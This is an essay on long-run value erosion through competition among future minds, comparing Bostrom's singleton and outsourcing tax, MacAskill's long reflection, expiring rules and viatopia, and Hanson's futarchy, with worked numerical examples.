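Assadi thinks an evolutionary future would be hard to avoid without at least one of these conditions. For anyone who considers it inevitable in that case,

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

If these probabilities are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 21%. If all three are 0.2, the minimum is 0.8%. One very low probability can reduce the minimum just as much, since 0.7, 0.6 and 0.02 also give about 0.8%. These figures assume that people survive and stay in control. With a 20% chance that extinction or an AI takeover comes first, the 21% falls to about 17%.

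The formula needs the probability that strong coordination will be missing given that there is no world government, which may differ from the overall probability. If states distrust each other too much to form a world government, they will probably also find it hard to coordinate in other ways. Someone who puts the overall probability at 40% might raise it to 60% on learning that there will be no world government. Using 40% in the formula would then make the minimum too low.

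The premise that one of the three is necessary may be false. Competition might happen to favour what most people would have chosen. Patient altruists might keep their share of the world's resources if their values didn't put them at a competitive disadvantage. New technology might keep changing which practices succeed, so that none has time to take over. Assadi himself observes that practices can be very widespread even when they put the countries that adopt them at a disadvantage. He thinks this is true of the many countries that restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels.

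Nor would any of the conditions be sufficient. A world government might not understand the long-run effects of its decisions, and it might collapse. One that lasted a million years would have ruled for only a small fraction of the time that the Earth can support life. Let q be the chance of an evolutionary future if all three conditions are missing, and r the chance if at least one is present. With the first set of probabilities above,

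P(evolutionary future) = 0.21q + 0.79r.

Assadi's formula gives about 25% if q is 0.8 and r is 0.1, but only about 8% if q is 0.3 and r is 0.02, well below the supposed minimum of 21%. The formula therefore shows what someone who accepts his premise must believe to dismiss the danger, but it can't show that the danger is at least 21%.

### Bostrom's case for changing what succeeds

If competition would by default favour minds that feel nothing or never stop working, as in Bostrom's scenarios, people might try to prevent such minds from ever appearing. Copying errors would be easy to prevent, because a digital mind could check each copy against the original before running it. But minds could also change as they learned, added new abilities, combined modules from different sources or met new ideas. Preventing all these changes might require a static society that banned experiments and enhancement,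 which Bostrom thinks would be undesirable in itself.

Even that would fail if some of the original population already wanted to multiply above all else. Bostrom is sure that some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove them. If the copies of one such mind doubled in number every week, there would be over a billion after 30 weeks. He calls prevention a "non-starter" as the main strategy, though he thinks governments should sometimes ban clearly dangerous types, such as powerful AI systems hostile to human values.

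His alternative is to change the conditions so that the ways of life people value are also the ones that succeed. Laws and customs already affect who prospers and who has children, and societies would use that influence deliberately. A government could tax minds that outsource most of their abilities and subsidise eudaemonic agents, conscious beings who keep interests such as art and friendship.

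For example, suppose outsourcers own 80% of an economy and their wealth grows by 5% a year, while eudaemonic agents own 20% and theirs grows by 4%. Without intervention, the eudaemonic share would fall to 1% in about 335 years. If the government took 4% of the outsourcers' income and gave it to the eudaemonic agents, both groups would grow by 4.8% a year and their shares would stay the same.

Even if a ban on outsourcing gave eudaemonic agents the whole economy, growth would slow to 4%, and after about 210 years they would be poorer than under the tax. This is why Bostrom does not want to eliminate every type of mind that lacks what we value. Unfeeling robots could be useful neighbours as long as they left enough resources for everyone else.

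But the tax would fail if only one country applied it. A rival of the same size, made up only of untaxed outsourcers, would keep growing by 5% a year. If growth could continue for 1,000 years, the rival's economy would become almost seven times as large as the taxing country's. Selection would then act between countries instead of within them. Governments that foresaw this might drop their subsidies long before a rival overtook them. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution for long.

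Bostrom's examples of this power include a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, and even a widely shared moral code that provides for its own enforcement. A singleton could do very little most of the time and allow experiments, since it could step in later if one threatened its constitution.

Such a power would also have to control distant colonies. Bostrom suggests giving all colonists a fundamental desire to obey a few basic laws, one of which would require them to pass this desire on ever more reliably. If each generation in a line of colonies had a 1 in 1,000 chance of abandoning the laws, the chance of this happening within 1,000 generations would be 63%. If better safeguards halved the risk every generation, the total chance would never exceed 1 in 500.

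Bostrom and Assadi differ less than they seem to, because Bostrom counts a stable alliance as a singleton. They differ most over defence. A region that could resist any attack would not need to grow as fast as its rivals, so it could keep its subsidies. Bostrom could still object that rivals would take the unclaimed stars, as he does in the case of eudaemonic agents keeping a single solar system.

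### The lock-in paradox

A power that can decide which kinds of mind flourish might choose badly. Bostrom warns that a singleton could reduce some risks while increasing the risk of a permanent, global oppressive regime. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a worldwide totalitarian state might be unusually stable because its rulers would have no free country to compare themselves with and could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. Assadi also cites Hanson's worry that a world government without competitors might "rot", just as old firms and old software tend to work less well over time.

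MacAskill recognises part of this problem in *What We Owe the Future*, where he describes a "lock-in paradox" (quoted in Hanson's review on Overcoming Bias). People must lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. For example, a society that wanted to keep its values open to change might make freedom of speech permanent. If a majority could abolish free speech, one generation could prevent all later ones from hearing the case for restoring it.

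Hanson objects that a central power (or a global mob) strong enough to limit competition between nations could also lock in one set of values, and he complains that MacAskill does not even consider this risk. Competition may eventually make values converge too, but Hanson guesses that they would converge a lot faster if people empowered central organisations to regulate competition. He suspects that many people want such regulation because they think they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose. He does not include MacAskill among them, since MacAskill doubts that today's popular values are the best ones.

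This objection is stronger against rules that take more power to enforce. A treaty against conquest needs enough force to defeat an invader. A rule that a committee must approve every new moral movement needs constant surveillance, and it gives the committee direct control over which values spread. But even the treaty would not be neutral, because it would favour values that spread through persuasion, trade or large families.

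Hanson's alternative also leaves someone in power. If nobody limits competition, the strongest state may conquer the others and impose its values. MacAskill expects an "entirely laissez-faire approach" to end this way. Hanson is less worried because he doubts that any one power will suddenly pull far ahead. They therefore disagree partly about AI and military technology, and evidence about how quickly a leading country could outgrow its rivals would help settle that part of the disagreement.

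Eric Schliesser, writing on Crooked Timber, objects that MacAskill and his movement presume to act as humanity's partial legislators without its consent. MacAskill wants to preserve many values and promote open-minded, exploratory ones, but Schliesser argues that real pluralism also means tolerating people who are closed-minded and averse to moral risk. He expects people to resist being forced to take part in aims they find repugnant. A programme for keeping the future open could therefore fail politically, because many people want to rule some futures out.

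### What should people hold fixed?

Several proposals try to fix as little as possible.

| Proposal | What it holds fixed | What it leaves open | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long period of reflection | Peace, and a delay before irreversible decisions | Which values people finally adopt | Selection continues during the debate |
| Rules that expire | The duty to decide again | The content of each rule | Good rules lapse, or rulers control their renewal |
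| Protected diversity | Limits on any one culture's power | Values within each culture | Cruel customs survive |
| Government guided by prediction markets | A long-term goal and a way to choose policies | The policies themselves | The goal rewards the wrong things |
| A society well placed to improve | Safety, debate and the institutions that protect them | The final destination | Nobody can tell whether society is on course |

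MacAskill and Ord have promoted the first of these under the name "the long reflection". People would make the world safe from catastrophe and then debate what a flourishing society would be. MacAskill thinks it would be worth spending many centuries on this before locking in any values or spreading to other stars. Hanson expects little from this because he doubts that deliberation has changed values much so far, though he thinks more of it probably wouldn't hurt.

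Peace and debate would not stop selection. Suppose the members of a group that makes up 1% of the population each have 20% more successors per generation than other people. After 500 years, or 20 generations, the group would make up about 28% of the people taking part in the reflection, even without persuading anyone. The organisers could limit family size or give each group a fixed number of votes, but both measures would require much more control. Someone would also have to stop any group from leaving early and claiming other star systems before the reflection ended.

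### Rules that expire

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should lapse unless people renew them, perhaps every 20 years. If AI systems made society change much faster, they could lapse after a set amount of computation instead of a set number of years. He proposes this partly because AGI might enforce permanent commitments, and partly because nobody yet knows what rights AI systems should have or who should own resources in space.

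Thomas Jefferson defended a similar idea in a letter to James Madison, arguing that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years. A more recent example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later, which took another four years. MacAskill says the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

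An expiry date doesn't guarantee that a law will end. If voters have a 95% chance of renewing it every 20 years, it will last 400 years on average and have about an 8% chance of surviving for 1,000 years. But a government might use each term to weaken the opposition. If the chance of losing the vote started at 5% and halved every time, the law would have about a 90% chance of never lapsing. In that case, an expiry clause would only make a permanent regime appear to have consent.

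The clause also applies to good and bad laws alike, so a ban on slavery would face the same regular votes as a foolish tax. Societies could make a few protections permanent and let everything else expire, but they would have to agree on which ones, and that raises the lock-in paradox again. Expiry seems best suited to decisions that people must make soon but understand poorly. It is much less useful against selection that takes thousands of years, because every generation would have to renew the restraint, including generations whose values selection had already changed.

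Some restraints could begin later instead of ending early. MacAskill suggests that limits on claiming resources in space might take effect once the space economy is 1% as large as Earth's. Countries might accept such a rule more readily while none of them knows who will be ahead. At present, he thinks the most likely rule is "seizers keepers", under which whoever reaches the resources first keeps them.

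### Protecting many cultures

MacAskill also wants more cultural and political diversity, so that people can see how different ways of life turn out. *What We Owe the Future* suggests international norms or laws to prevent any country from becoming too populous, much as competition law prevents one company from dominating a market. This would work against the spread of values through population growth, but it would limit the population of each country rather than the total number of people who share the same values. A country that reached the limit could split in two, and both halves could keep the same religion, laws and family size.

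Diversity can also speed up selection, because selection acts on differences. Suppose a norm gives the societies that hold it a 10% advantage per generation. Its share rises by about 0.1 percentage points in a generation when 1% of societies hold it, and by about 2.4 points when half do. Protecting many cultures therefore keeps more values in existence, but it does not stop the most competitive values from spreading unless something also protects the weaker ones.

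Hanson would welcome some of that competition, since he thinks it once kept norms workable. MacAskill wants the better arguments to win, and points out that greater fertility or faster growth does not make a society morally superior. A world with many cultures could serve either aim, depending on what happens to the cultures that fall behind. Ideas may survive a society's collapse if people can leave as it fails and take their ideas with them. But if outsiders must leave every culture alone, some children will grow up under customs they would have rejected had they known about others.

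### Hanson's own remedies

Hanson does not want to leave culture entirely to chance either. In *3 Levels of Culture Fixes* he distinguishes three approaches. The first is to reverse particular trends, such as low fertility, the second is to change how cultural evolution works, and the third is to hand the whole problem to a more competent form of government. In his poll, 28% chose the first, 20% the second and 31% the third, and the other 21% thought that none would work or that the problem was not worth solving.

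Most of his possible solutions would give humanity little conscious control over its future. *Culture-Guiding Futarchy* describes the exception he likes best. In a futarchy, citizens choose how to measure success, betting markets estimate how each proposed policy would affect that measure, and the government adopts the policies estimated to raise it. According to The Generalist's *Modern Meditations* (2025), several organisations are testing futarchy, mostly in cryptocurrency.

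Hanson would give perhaps 30% of the weight to a "sacred" goal that a collapsing civilisation could not reach, such as getting a million people to live in space as early as possible. The rest would go to ordinary aims such as peace, income and leisure. Suppose market prices imply that a policy would raise the score for ordinary aims by 2 points and lower the score for the sacred goal by 10. With a 30% weight on the sacred goal, the total changes by 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 10 = −1.6, so the government rejects the policy. With a 10% weight, the total rises by 0.8, so the government adopts it. Hanson thinks people might proudly make sacrifices for a sacred goal that they would refuse for a mundane one.

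The proposal holds a goal fixed and leaves the methods open, which is risky if the goal is a poor stand-in for what people care about. For example, a brutal society might settle space sooner than a free one. Citizens could add freedom to the measure, but they would have to foresee everything important that the policies might sacrifice. The markets must also price events that may be a century away, so traders would mostly be betting on what later traders will believe.

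If citizens can vote to reduce the goal's weight, the cultural drift that Hanson wants to correct may lead them to do so. If they can't, the founders have locked in one of their own values. As a compromise, a rule requiring large majorities over several decades would make the goal slow to change but not permanent.

### Viatopia and ordinary liberalism

Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea, viatopia, which is an intermediate stage from which a society can reach a near-best future without yet knowing what that future looks like. MacAskill contrasts this with designing a utopia, which he thinks has gone badly because each generation's perfect society looks terrible to its descendants. He also contrasts it with solving urgent problems one at a time. During a rapid transition to superintelligent AI, he says, people would face many huge problems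 at once and would need a way to decide which mattered most.

MacAskill borrows a method from the philosopher John Rawls, who described "primary goods", such as health and freedom of thought, that rational people want whatever else they want. He suggests that societies have primary goods too, including scientific knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. He also adds conditions for steering well: many futures should remain possible, people should want to reflect on their values, and better arguments should win over time. The structures that secure all this should also be hard to overturn.

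That last condition brings back the lock-in paradox, because a society can't keep every option open and also protect itself against the option of abandoning openness. MacAskill calls his list provisional, and its items are less neutral than they look. The Amish, for instance, would not agree that more technology is useful whatever a society's goals. It would also be hard to know whether a society was on track for a near-best future without some idea of what such a future contains.

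Even so, viatopia is a better target than a finished utopia for anyone who is unsure of their values. A society that avoids war and lets people argue can correct more kinds of mistake than one that does neither. But the idea doesn't include a defence against rivals who put all their resources into growth. To defend itself, such a society would still need one of Assadi's three conditions, or some luck in what competition favours.

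*Liberalism Forever* (2026) argues that longtermists have underestimated the more familiar tools of free markets and democratic governments that correct market failures. It holds that choosing the right institutions may matter more than imagining the best future. Bostrom's tax on outsourcing fits this approach well because it resembles a pollution tax, which lets factories keep producing but makes them pay for the damage they do to others.

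But a democracy can tax only the people and companies it governs, so a tax on a worldwide problem needs either a treaty or a larger state. A democracy's electorate can also change. MacAskill points out that if digital beings had full voting rights, they would soon hold almost all the votes. A million digital citizens who doubled in number every year would outnumber eight billion humans after 13 years. If competition had shaped their values, they might vote to repeal the laws that restrained competition. Denying them the vote would keep those laws in place, but it could be a terrible injustice if they had feelings and interests.

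### Could it work, and at what risk?

Rival powers might agree to limit competition if they had enough to lose. MacAskill argues that being sure of most of a very large pie is better than gambling on all of it. Suppose a country could either share a new technology and be certain of an economy of 800 units, or race for control with an 80% chance of 1,000 units and a 20% chance of 1. Both choices average about 800 units. But if each tenfold increase in wealth adds one point of value, sharing is worth 2.9 points and racing averages 2.4.

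Assadi discusses a similar argument and warns that it depends on how people value wealth today. Leaders might care more about beating a rival than about being rich, and competition could favour minds that always want more. Agreements would therefore be easiest to make early, before selection had produced leaders with no interest in them. MacAskill adds that the United States and China would probably discover each other's cheating quickly, so each would have a reason to keep its promises. But he thinks some rules would be very hard to verify, especially rules meant to slow software improvements.

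Assadi defines the tractability of value erosion as its probability if nobody acts minus its probability if people make their best reasonable effort to prevent it. He expects this difference to be small. People who worry most about value erosion tend to think that decision-makers have little influence on history, so they should also doubt that their own decisions will prevent it. This is a good reason for modesty, but not a decisive one, because technology may give future decision-makers far more influence than past ones had.

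The effort could also do harm. Suppose a campaign for world government reduced the chance of an evolutionary future from 21% to 19% but raised the chance of a permanent global tyranny from 1% to 4%. The campaign would probably be a mistake even if it reduced the first chance by three percentage points and raised the second by only two. An evolutionary future is defined only as one that almost nobody would have chosen, so it might turn out well, whereas a permanent tyranny would almost certainly be terrible.

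Assadi suggests that promoting coordination among many powers may be more promising than promoting a world government. MacAskill worries that a single AI project could concentrate too much power. If one country led, he would want power spread among several companies or branches of government, and he also considers a coalition of democracies or a fully global project. Such arrangements would restrain competition less reliably than Bostrom's singleton, because members could leave or cheat. But the same independence would let a member refuse to go along if the others began to impose bad values.
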